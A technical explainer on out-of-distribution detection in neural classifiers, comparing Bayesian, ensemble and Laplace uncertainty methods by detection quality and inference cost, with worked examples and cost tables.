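# Out-of-distribution detection against inference cost: comparing Bayesian and ensemble uncertainty methods on Pareto frontiers

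## What do these methods estimate, and how is detection scored?

Out-of-distribution detection means identifying inputs to a deployed model that do not resemble its training data. A standard classifier cannot reject such inputs. A network with ten classes gives every image ten probabilities that sum to one, even if the image belongs to none of the classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its top class an average probability of 91%.

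An uncertainty score is a number reported with the prediction that should rise on unfamiliar inputs. The system around the network uses the prediction if the score is below a threshold. If the score is above it, the system rejects the input, defers to a person or raises an alarm. Xia and Bouganis, in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, give the example of a self-driving car that classifies a bear as a car. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a driving network that disengages early enough for the human driver to take over. A high score is useful in such cases even though the prediction may be worthless.

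Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a large detection benchmark, defines this more precisely: a distribution is OOD when nearly all of its probability mass lies where the training distribution has practically none. The definition covers inputs and labels together, so a photograph of a car is OOD for an animal classifier, but a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID because its correct label is one of the classes.

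### Averaging over plausible weights

Training ends with one set of weights, but many other sets would have fitted the same data about as well. Bayesian methods take the alternatives into account. They start from a prior distribution over the weights w, update it on the training data D, and average the predictions for an input x over the resulting posterior distribution p(w | D):

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

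The left-hand side is the predictive distribution over labels y. Weights that fit the data badly contribute almost nothing to it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the posterior is intractable for all but the simplest networks, so practical methods average a limited number of predictions. Some methods draw posterior samples, which are sets of weights taken at random from an approximation to p(w | D). A deep ensemble instead trains several networks, its members, from different random starts and averages their outputs.

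That average mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster. The forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, which is roughly aleatoric uncertainty. If the forecaster instead estimates a 20% chance from little data, the doubt about that estimate is epistemic. An OOD input should raise the epistemic part, because the training data did little to determine what the network should predict there.

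Entropy puts numbers on both. The entropy of a set of class probabilities, −Σ p log p, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it evenly. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and it measures total uncertainty. The average of the individual predictions' entropies stands for the aleatoric part. Subtracting that average from the predictive entropy leaves the mutual information, a score of disagreement that many papers call BALD, for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement". Three ensembles of two members, each choosing between two classes, show how the scores behave (natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat):

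| Member predictions | Averaged prediction | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

These ensembles all have the same predictive entropy. Members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are each confident but disagree, which is the pattern one hopes for on an OOD input. Members that both predict (0.5, 0.5) agree that neither class is more likely, as they might on a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, and a detector based on predictive entropy could flag that ordinary digit as OOD. Mutual information works less well on the bottom row, where the members also favour opposite classes but the score is close to zero because neither member is confident.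 Gillis and Trappenberg list this as a known fault of mutual information.

The number of predictions also limits mutual information. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that with N predictions over C classes, mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the smaller of N and C. A single prediction therefore scores log 1 = 0 on every input. With five members and ten classes, mutual information can reach at most 1.609 nats, while predictive entropy can reach 2.303. They also trained image classifiers with three classes held out as OOD data. The average member entropy, nominally the aleatoric part, often detected the held-out classes better than mutual information did. The textbook advice to use the epistemic score, mutual information, for OOD detection is therefore only a reasonable default.

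The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty includes the claim that more data would remove it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this does not always hold when mutual information is the measure. Young's construction has two regions of inputs. Every training example comes from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, the label equals a hidden bit, and data from region 0 carries no information about that bit. For a query in region 1, the mutual information between the hidden bit and the label stays at 0.693 nats however much training data is added from region 0, but one labelled example from region 1 reduces it to zero. Similarly, more ID data may not reduce uncertainty about OOD inputs.

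Young also shows that ensemble disagreement can miss the quantity it is supposed to estimate. If training drives every member to the same predictor, disagreement falls to zero while the true epistemic term stays positive. If the members instead fit a fixed dataset exactly, which is closer to ordinary practice with deep ensembles, their variance reflects the random initial weights, and a training setting determines its scale. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way split is too coarse for all the quantities researchers want from it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises the broader objection that a classifier learns to tell its own classes apart, which is a different problem from telling where an input came from, and that this mismatch causes some detection errors. Whether a given score detects OOD inputs has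 to be measured.

### Counting pairs

Suppose a detector gives three ID inputs the scores 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and three OOD inputs the scores 0.30, 0.35 and 0.90. The AUROC is the fraction of the nine ID-OOD pairs in which the OOD input scores higher. The OOD input at 0.90 outscores all three ID inputs, and those at 0.30 and 0.35 outscore two each, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID input, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so even a badly overconfident network can have a high AUROC. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, real digits tended to get higher top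 class probabilities than the 91% on random noise, and this probability separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

A deployed system needs a single threshold. FPR@95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. The toy example has only three ID inputs, so accepting 95% means accepting all three. That puts the threshold at 0.40, which also accepts the OOD inputs at 0.30 and 0.35, giving an FPR@95 of 2/3.

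Papers disagree on which class is positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses ID inputs, as above. Zhang and colleagues use OOD inputs, as does *What Information Matters?* (2026), which defines FPR@95 as the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the six toy scores, this definition gives 1/3, because only the ID input at 0.40 is wrongly flagged. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but an FPR@95 copied from one paper into another's table may measure something different from the other values there. With ID as the positive class, an engineer can set the threshold from ID data alone, which is useful when no OOD data is available before deployment, as Xia and Bouganis assume.

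Neither number reflects how rare OOD inputs are in use, and *What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can look too good when they are scarce. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR@95 of 20% catches 80 of them but also flags 5% of the 99,900 ID inputs. That is 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the flagged inputs are OOD.

### Tasks that look similar

The same kind of threshold can guard against ordinary mistakes on ID inputs. In selective classification, the system answers only when the uncertainty score is low enough. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Coverage at 5% risk is the largest share it can answer while keeping that error rate at or below 5%. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes a variant that fixes the coverage and minimises the risk. Geifman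 and El-Yaniv used a network that classified 93.54% of its validation images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used the top class probability to decide when to answer, and coverage was 96% for a target risk of 5% and 79% for a target of 1%.

When the network misclassifies an ID image, a high uncertainty score for that image counts as a success in selective classification but as a false alarm in OOD detection. Xia and Bouganis therefore also test a combined task in which the system should reject both misclassified ID inputs and OOD inputs.

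Calibration is a separate property. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a classifier can achieve this by returning the overall class frequencies for every input. Such a classifier would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 as an OOD detector, because every input would get the same score.

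Accuracy under distribution shift concerns images that have changed, through blur or noise for instance, but still belong to the known classes. Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on images under 80 distortions (16 types at five strengths) and found that good calibration on the ordinary test set did not guarantee good calibration on the distorted images. A network should still try to classify a blurred dog, but none of its classes is correct for a fully OOD image, so the only useful response is a high uncertainty score.

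### The usual test data

OOD images vary in difficulty, and researchers divide them into near-OOD and far-OOD. In *COOkeD* (2025), near-OOD images differ from the ID images only in what they show, while far-OOD images also look markedly different. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sort the test sets by content. Their near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show objects such as bottles and apples, and their far-OOD sets contain digits, textures and scenery. The 1,000 classes of the much larger ImageNet collection are too varied for that approach, so they group its OOD test sets by how well existing detectors do on them, which means that the "near" label partly reflects where current methods fail.

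In a common test, researchers train a network on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, and then compute uncertainty scores for unseen images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses test sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 SVHN images, so the AUROC summarises about 260 million pairs of one image from each set. These pairs cover only one kind of OOD image, which is far-OOD. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two datasets to compare detection with cost.

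Many of the scores that best separate OOD from ID inputs take a lot of computation at test time, while fast scores often separate them less well. Bergna and colleagues call this the robustness–efficiency trade-off. Robustness here means only how well a score separates the two groups, and efficiency means a low inference cost, which is the computation, time or memory that each input takes.

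## Why are Bayesian and ensemble methods slow at test time?

A plain classifier needs one forward pass (one run through the network) per input. Bayesian and ensemble methods usually need many passes, or derivatives of the output as well, because they approximate the average prediction over plausible weights, ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

For a deep network, this integral has no closed form. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as p(D | w) p(w) / Z, where Z = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw is itself an integral over every weight. Computing the likelihood p(D | w) involves passing each training input through many nonlinear layers, so it cannot be integrated exactly over w. Even if the posterior were Gaussian, p(y | x, w) would still depend nonlinearly on w, and its average would have no formula. Integrating numerically on a grid is also infeasible. ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 50 layers, has 25.6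 million weights, so trying only two values of each would take 2^25,600,000 forward passes.

### Averaging sampled networks

The most general approximation is Monte Carlo integration. It draws S sets of weights from a distribution q(w) used in place of the posterior, runs the input through the network once with each set, and averages the S predictions. New weights change the activations from the first layer onwards, so the basic form reuses no computation between passes and needs S full passes for each input.

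If the probability of some class has standard deviation σ across weights drawn from q, the average of S independent draws has standard error σ/√S. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many passes. With σ = 0.2, the error is 0.089 for 5 passes, 0.045 for 20 and 0.022 for 80. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, which is why sampling is feasible for a network with millions of them.

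Disagreement scores are also biased when S is small. Suppose half of the plausible weights predict (0.9, 0.1) for an input and the other half predict (0.1, 0.9), like the confident but disagreeing ensemble above. The exact mutual information is again 0.368 nats. Two random samples agree half of the time, which gives an estimate of zero, so the average estimate is 0.184. With four samples it is 0.281. This bias would not change the AUROC if it lowered every input's score by the same proportion. The randomness does more damage, because half of all sample pairs give this input the same score as an input on which every plausible network agrees.

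More passes reduce only the sampling error. If the approximate posterior q differs from the true posterior, the average converges to the wrong value. Gillis and Trappenberg cite comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a compute-intensive sampler that comes much closer to the true posterior. In those comparisons, approximations that use less compute often differed substantially from it.

A deep ensemble has no explicit q. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, introduced ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks for estimating uncertainty. They train all M members on the full dataset, each in a different random order. Results got worse when they trained each member on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Their default is M = 5, which requires five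 forward passes per input and five stored networks. At 32 bits per weight, each copy of ResNet-50 takes 102 MB.

Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra copies, but it needs a network trained with dropout and S passes per input. During training, dropout sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero, and engineers normally switch it off at test time. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on, so that each pass uses a new random subset of the units, and average the results. They prove that training with dropout fits an approximate posterior for a related probabilistic model, a deep Gaussian process, which justifies treating the random subnetworks as posterior samples. In one test, they trained networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements and made a prediction far beyond the data. The network was wrong with high confidence when dropout was off,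 while Monte Carlo dropout gave a prediction that was no better but had large uncertainty.

A variational network learns q directly. In the usual version, each weight has its own independent Gaussian, which doubles the number of parameters. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to bring q close to the posterior. At test time, the system draws new values for all the weights before each of S passes, which for ResNet-50 adds 25.6 million random draws to each pass. *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Deng, Zhou and Zhu, 2022) used 20 passes per input for its variational baseline. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, also need one pass per sample, but they have no compact q to draw from and must store each sample as a full set of weights.

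Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run concurrently, so the running time need not grow. This is true if the hardware has spare capacity. The total computation is still S times that of one pass, and on a busy server the extra passes compete with other work.

### A Gaussian around the trained weights

Laplace approximations avoid repeated sampling of whole networks by making the integral simple enough to solve. David MacKay applied this eighteenth-century idea to neural networks in 1992. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) reviews the modern variants and provides software for them.

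The method starts from the trained weights w*, which minimise the training loss L(w). With ordinary weight decay, L(w) is the negative logarithm of the posterior up to a constant. Near the minimum the slope is zero, so the loss is approximately a quadratic bowl:

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Taking the exponential of −L turns the bowl into a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance Σ = H⁻¹. Where the loss curves sharply, the data determined the weights well, so the variance is small. The method is post-hoc, meaning an engineer can add it to a finished network, for instance with *laplax* (2025), a package for JAX.

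The true Hessian of a network is awkward to compute and may not give a valid covariance, so most implementations replace it with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix:

H ≈ Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ Λₙ J(xₙ) + I/σ₀²

J(x) is the Jacobian, a table with one row per class and one column per weight. Each entry is the derivative of a logit (a class's score before the network converts scores to probabilities) with respect to a weight. Λₙ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits of training example n, and σ₀² is the prior variance of each weight.

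One could now draw weights from the Gaussian and run the network with them, but Daxberger and colleagues report that this can perform poorly. The Gauss–Newton matrix implicitly treats the network as linear in its weights, and predictions from the original nonlinear network do not match that assumption. Linearised Laplace therefore predicts with the linear version too:

f_lin(x, w) = f(x, w*) + J(x)(w − w*)

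A linear function of a Gaussian variable is also Gaussian, so the logits are Gaussian with mean f(x, w*), the output of the original network, and covariance J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ.

A model with two weights and one output shows why this covariance might detect OOD inputs. Suppose it was trained on 100 examples, all with Jacobian (1, 1), so that only the sum of the weights affected its outputs. Let each example contribute curvature 1, and let the prior variance be 1. Then H has 101 on the diagonal and 100 off it. For another input with Jacobian (1, 1), the output variance is 2/201, or about 0.01. For an input with Jacobian (1, −1), the variance is 2, because the output depends on the difference between the weights, which the data did not constrain.

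The remaining step converts Gaussian logits into class probabilities. Deng and colleagues do this with 512 random draws, which take little compute because they sample the logits directly and need no further network passes. A common alternative, the probit approximation, uses a formula instead. For two classes, it divides the logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the logit's variance. If both toy inputs had a logit of 3, the plain network would give each a probability of 0.95. The probit approximation would keep the familiar input at 0.95 and lower the unfamiliar one to 0.90.

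### The size of the problem

The matrices in J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ are huge. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights and 1,000 classes, so its Jacobian for one image has 2.56 × 10¹⁰ entries. At 32 bits each, these take about 102 GB, a thousand times the size of the network and more than the 80 GB of memory on the larger Nvidia A100 processor. The Jacobian also depends on the image, so nobody can compute it in advance.

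Σ is the same for every image, but it has 25.6 million rows and 25.6 million columns, so its 6.6 × 10¹⁴ entries take up 2.6 petabytes. In *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace*, Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022) found that the largest of their test networks whose covariance fit on an A100 had 46,024 weights.

Computing the Jacobian takes time as well as memory. One backward pass gives the derivatives of a single output with respect to all weights, and takes time comparable to a forward pass. A model with a thousand classes therefore needs a thousand backward passes. If only the variance of each logit is needed, the system can process the rows one at a time and hold at most 102 MB of the Jacobian at once, but it still has to run every backward pass.

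These backward passes explain why papers seem to disagree about whether Laplace is single-pass. Gillis and Trappenberg class full-network linearised Laplace among methods with an analytic, single-pass prediction, while Bergna and colleagues mark Laplace as not single-pass. The linearised method needs only one ordinary forward pass, but the derivatives can take far more compute than the passes of a five-member ensemble. The problem is much smaller with few outputs, because a ten-class network needs only ten backward passes per image.

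### What the shortcuts give up

The simplest shortcut keeps only the diagonal of H. Σ then stores one variance per weight, which takes 102 MB for ResNet-50, and no correlations between weights. In the two-weight example, only the correlations distinguished the familiar input from the unfamiliar one. The diagonal of H is (101, 101), and its inverse gives both inputs a variance of 2/101, or about 0.02, so the score can no longer separate them. Real networks are less extreme, but Daxberger and colleagues found diagonal covariances significantly worse than the next option and advise against them. This shortcut also still requires the Jacobian, so the thousand backward passes remain.

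Kronecker-factored covariance, usually called KFAC, keeps some correlations within each layer and drops all those between layers. It represents a layer's curvature as the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. The final layer of ResNet-50 connects 2,048 features to 1,000 classes. A full covariance of its roughly two million weights would have 4.2 × 10¹² entries, whereas the two factors together have 5.2 million and take 21 MB. Inverting the product requires inverting only the two factors, which reduces computation.

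Evidence on how well KFAC over all weights works is mixed. Daxberger and colleagues call it a good compromise between detail and speed. Deng and colleagues got very poor results with a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, which they could not explain. Negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives the correct class a higher probability, was 0.282 for the plain network, 0.728 with diagonal covariance and 0.852 with KFAC. Antorán and colleagues also found that KFAC overestimated uncertainty on ImageNet and predicted test labels worse than the plain network did.

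Last-layer Laplace removes the Jacobian problem by treating only the final layer's weights as uncertain and fixing the rest. The logits are the final weights multiplied by the feature vector h, so their derivatives with respect to those weights are the entries of h. The forward pass has already computed these, so no backward pass is needed. Linearisation introduces no error because the logits are linear in these weights. If the covariance is a single Kronecker product of an input factor A and an output factor B, the covariance of the logits is (hᵀAh)B. Only the number hᵀAh changes from image to image, and computing it for ResNet-50 takes about 4.2 million multiplications.

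Treating only the last layer as uncertain ignores all uncertainty about the features. If the earlier layers map an OOD image to nearly the same features as a training image, the variance will be nearly the same too. Even so, Daxberger and colleagues found that the last-layer version typically worked better than treating all the weights as uncertain, because the full version tended to underfit. They made last-layer Laplace with KFAC the default in their software. In Deng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, it scored 0.271, a modest improvement on the plain network.

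Sampled Laplace keeps all the weights and their correlations but never builds J or Σ. Antorán and colleagues draw S weight vectors from the Gaussian before deployment. Each vector solves an optimisation problem that includes random noise, constructed so that the solutions have exactly the right covariance. At test time, the system multiplies the Jacobian by each stored vector. Automatic differentiation can compute each product in a single forward-mode pass, which carries a derivative alongside every activation. Each linear layer needs two more matrix products for the derivative than in an ordinary pass, but the amount of arithmetic grows with network size at the same rate.

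The number of passes then depends on the number of samples, S, instead of the number of classes. Antorán and colleagues used 64 samples for a 100-class problem and 90 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Sampling reintroduces Monte Carlo error. A variance estimated from S Gaussian draws has a relative standard error of √(2/S), which is 15% for 90 draws. The 90 vectors also occupy 9.2 GB for ResNet-50. To prepare them, Antorán and colleagues ran six rounds of tuning at about 26 hours each on a Google TPU, and the prior variance had still not fully settled. On digit classifiers small enough for an exact calculation, 64 samples matched the exact predictions more closely than diagonal or KFAC covariance did, and the advantage grew with network size.

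ELLA, which Deng and colleagues introduced, also uses forward-mode passes but chooses its directions systematically. It uses the neural tangent kernel κ(x, x′) = J(x) J(x′)ᵀ, which measures how similarly the network's outputs for two inputs respond to changes in the weights. The Laplace covariance can be written in terms of this kernel alone, but computing it exactly requires a matrix with one row for every pair of training image and class, or 1.2 billion rows for ImageNet. ELLA instead uses the Nyström method, a standard way to approximate a large kernel matrix from a sample of its entries. It samples 2,000 image-class pairs, computes their gradients, and extracts the K directions in weight space that account for most of the kernel. With K = 20, each test image needs 20 forward-mode passes. These produce a 1,000 by 20 matrix instead of the full Jacobian's 25.6 billion entries, and the remaining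 algebra uses a 20 by 20 matrix.

ELLA discards the variance in every direction it does not keep, which is a potential weakness for OOD detection. In the two-weight example, all training gradients point along (1, 1), so ELLA keeps that direction. The familiar input gets the correct variance of 0.01, but the unfamiliar one, whose Jacobian is (1, −1), gets zero instead of the exact value of 2, so ELLA ranks the unfamiliar input as less uncertain. Deng and colleagues' error bound allows for this, because it contains the prior variance σ₀² as a term that does not shrink as the sample grows. Gradients in a real network overlap far more than in this example, and ELLA had the best negative log-likelihood of the Laplace variants in the CIFAR-10 test, at 0.233. It also ran on ImageNet, where the other variants ran out of memory or took too long to fit.

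Deng and colleagues also noticed that, for the whole family, the covariance keeps shrinking as the dataset grows, even if the model is wrong, because every training example adds curvature. On CIFAR-10, ELLA's test score improved and then worsened as they used more training images to fit it. They therefore stop adding data once the score on held-out images begins to worsen.

*Variational Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ortega, Rodriguez Santana and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) presents VaLLA, which treats the linearised network as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions defined by a kernel κ. VaLLA summarises the training data with a small set of representative inputs Z, called inducing points, and fits them by variational optimisation on small batches of data. The predictive covariance is κ(x, x) − κ(x, Z) B κ(Z, x), where the matrix B comes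 from the fit. The first term is the uncertainty before seeing any data, and the second is the reduction that the inducing points provide. For the unfamiliar input in the two-weight example, the reduction is zero, so the variance is correctly 2. But κ(x, x) requires the test input's own Jacobian, so VaLLA saves more computation when fitting the posterior than when predicting with many classes. It also overstates the variance of familiar inputs wherever the inducing points represent the training data poorly.

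### Costs side by side

In the table, C is the number of classes, and the sizes in brackets are for ResNet-50 at 32 bits per number. The Laplace rows assume the system computes the Jacobian by backpropagation unless the method avoids it.

| Method | Network passes per input | Extra algebra per input | Stored beyond the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1 forward | none | nothing |
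| Deep ensemble | M forward | average of M predictions | M − 1 more networks (410 MB for M = 5) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | S forward | random masks, average | nothing |
| Variational network | S forward | one random number per weight per pass, average | one standard deviation per weight (102 MB) |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | S forward | average of S predictions | S − 1 more sets of weights |
| Linearised Laplace, full covariance | 1 forward, C backward | J Σ Jᵀ over all weights | full covariance (2.6 PB) |
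| Linearised Laplace, diagonal | 1 forward, C backward | weighted sums of squared or multiplied derivatives | one variance per weight (102 MB) |
| Linearised Laplace, KFAC | 1 forward, C backward | Jacobian times two small matrices per layer | two small matrices per layer |
| Last-layer Laplace, KFAC | 1 forward | hᵀAh, then scaling of B | two matrices (21 MB) |
| Sampled Laplace | S forward-mode | covariance of S logit vectors | S weight vectors (9.2 GB for S = 90) |
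| ELLA | K forward-mode | C × K table times a K × K matrix | K weight vectors (2.0 GB for K = 20) and a K × K matrix |
| VaLLA | 1 forward, C backward | kernel between the input and each inducing point | inducing points and the matrix B |

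## How is inference cost measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Counting forward passes shows how computation grows with the number of samples or ensemble members, but not how much time, memory or electricity each input takes. Researchers report inference cost in several units, and a method that scores low in one can score high in another.

### Operations and parameters

A multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of MACs. The final layer of ResNet-50 needs about two million MACs per image, one for each weight, and the whole network needs 4.09 billion. The count depends only on the network and the size of the input, so it is the same on every machine.

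Many papers report floating-point operations (FLOPs) instead, but count them in two ways. *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) gives the example of multiplying two lists of n numbers element by element and summing the products. This takes 2n − 1 FLOPs if multiplications and additions count separately, and n if each pair counts as one multiply-accumulate operation (MAC). Under the first convention, a single ResNet-50 needs about 8.2 billion FLOPs. An ensemble of two needs about 8.2 billion MACs, so a reader who mixes the conventions could conclude that the second member adds no computation.

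Operation counts omit the time a processor spends fetching numbers from memory, as *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) points out. They also don't account for how many operations can run at the same time, which *The Framework Tax* (2023) emphasises.

The number of parameters determines how much storage a network needs, but it is a poor guide to computation. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, multiplies computation without adding any parameters. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which parameter count and computation move in opposite directions. A vision transformer cuts each image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. With patches 8 pixels wide, the model had 86.5 million parameters and took 78.5 billion FLOPs and 7.17 ms per image. With patches 64 pixels wide, it had 95.3 million parameters but took only 0.93 billion FLOPs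 and 0.11 ms, because the sequence was much shorter.

### Time, memory and energy

Latency is the time between giving the system an input, or a batch of inputs, and getting the result. Throughput is the number of inputs it processes per second. If a system processes a batch of 100 images in one second, its throughput is 100 images per second, but each image has a latency of one second. Larger batches usually raise throughput because they keep more of the processor busy, but they also make each image wait for the rest of its batch. Papers therefore tend to measure latency with a batch size of 1 and throughput with a large batch. Both figures depend on the processor, the software and the programmer's skill.

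Peak memory is the most memory the system uses at any moment, including weights and intermediate results. More parameters don't always mean higher peak memory, because a system can load only the weights it is currently using, as *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes. An ensemble could keep one member in memory at a time, but it would have to reload weights for every input or batch.

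Energy per input is average power multiplied by time, divided by the number of inputs processed in that time. It matters most for battery-powered devices. Moving data uses energy as well as time, so MACs are only a rough guide to energy use.

### Work that can run side by side

Each layer of a network needs the output of the layer before it, so layers must run in sequence. The multiplications within a layer are mostly independent and can run in parallel. Dehghani and colleagues compared a 48-layer vision transformer with one that had fewer but wider layers. The two had similar parameter counts and FLOPs, and the deep model was clearly more accurate relative to either measure. Its advantage was no longer clear when they compared accuracy against time per image, because the wide model had fewer sequential steps.

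Ensemble members do not depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. Suppose each of five members takes 40 ms. One device running them in turn needs 200 ms per input, while five devices running one member each need 40 ms plus the time to distribute the input and average the predictions. In both cases, the ensemble uses five times as many MACs as a plain network and roughly five times as much energy. The five devices have a throughput of 25 inputs per second as an ensemble, compared with 125 if each ran a plain network on separate inputs.

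The choice of cost measure can change which model looks best. When Dehghani and colleagues compared published image classifiers, EfficientNets had the best accuracy for a given number of parameters or FLOPs, while Swin transformers had the best accuracy for a given throughput. They recommend plotting results against every available cost measure and limiting efficiency claims to the tested set-up.

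The disagreement is smaller for ordinary networks on a single type of processor. In *Asymmetric Duos*, Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) measured the throughput of many standard image classifiers, and of pairs of one large and one smaller classifier, on an Nvidia V100 GPU. FLOPs accounted for 94% of the variation in throughput among single networks and 80% among pairs. The paper used FLOPs as its main measure because the count does not change with the hardware.

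### A reversal on ResNet-50

Xia and Bouganis measured three costs for ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet. They compared a single network with a deep ensemble of two, a cascade that runs the second member only on some images, and a Packed Ensemble, which runs several smaller members together inside one network. They measured throughput on a V100 in batches of 256 images and latency on an Intel Xeon CPU with one image at a time. Dividing the work by the time gives the rate in the last two columns.

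| Method | MACs per image | GPU throughput | CPU latency | MACs per second on GPU | MACs per second on CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 4.09 billion | 826 images/s | 39.7 ms | 3.38 trillion | 103 billion |
| Deep ensemble, 2 members | 8.18 billion | 439 images/s | 84.2 ms | 3.59 trillion | 97 billion |
| Packed Ensemble | 9.29 billion | 335 images/s | 67.6 ms | 3.11 trillion | 137 billion |

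The three measures nearly agree for the deep ensemble, which has 2.0 times the MACs, 1.9 times the GPU time per image and 2.1 times the CPU latency of the single network. The Packed Ensemble needs 14% more MACs than the deep ensemble and has 24% lower throughput, but its CPU latency is 20% lower.

The reversal comes from differences in how many MACs each method performed per second. On the CPU, the Packed Ensemble performed 41% more MACs per second than the deep ensemble, which more than made up for its extra computation. On the GPU, its rate was 13% lower than the deep ensemble's. This is probably because a single image leaves part of the CPU idle, and running several members together uses that idle part, whereas a batch of 256 images already keeps the GPU busy. The measurements cannot confirm this explanation because the processor and the batch size changed together.

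The latency result also depends on running the deep ensemble's two members one after the other. With a second CPU, they could run at the same time and finish in about 40 ms, much sooner than the Packed Ensemble on one CPU.

### Fifty passes for about ten times the time

*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven detection methods on a single Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU. The backbone was ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10. The paper's own method, HCM, splits the network's output into a magnitude and a direction, and uses how far the direction's length is from one as a sign of uncertainty.

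| Method | Computation | Latency (ms per image) | Images per second | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class probability (MSP) | 1 pass | 0.15–0.20 | 6,000–7,000 | 227 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 passes | 0.25–0.38 | 2,600–4,300 | 577 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 50 passes | 1.6–1.8 | about 600 | 227 |
| ODIN | 1 pass and a backward pass to the input | 0.36–0.66 | 1,500–2,800 | 452 |
| Energy score | 1 pass, sum over logits | 0.16–0.33 | 3,000–6,000 | 227 |
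| Mahalanobis distance (MDS) | 1 pass, distance between features | 0.20–0.36 | 4,900–5,900 | 228 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 1 pass, search through stored features | 0.51–0.66 | 1,500–2,000 | 227 |
| ViM | 1 pass, projection of features | 0.18–0.20 | 5,400–5,500 | 227 |
| fDBD | 1 pass, distance-based score | 0.21 | 4,700–6,300 | 228 |
| NCI | 1 pass, correlation-based score | 0.37 | 2,700–6,500 | 228 |
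| HCM | 1 pass, magnitude and direction | 0.19 | 5,000–6,800 | 226 |

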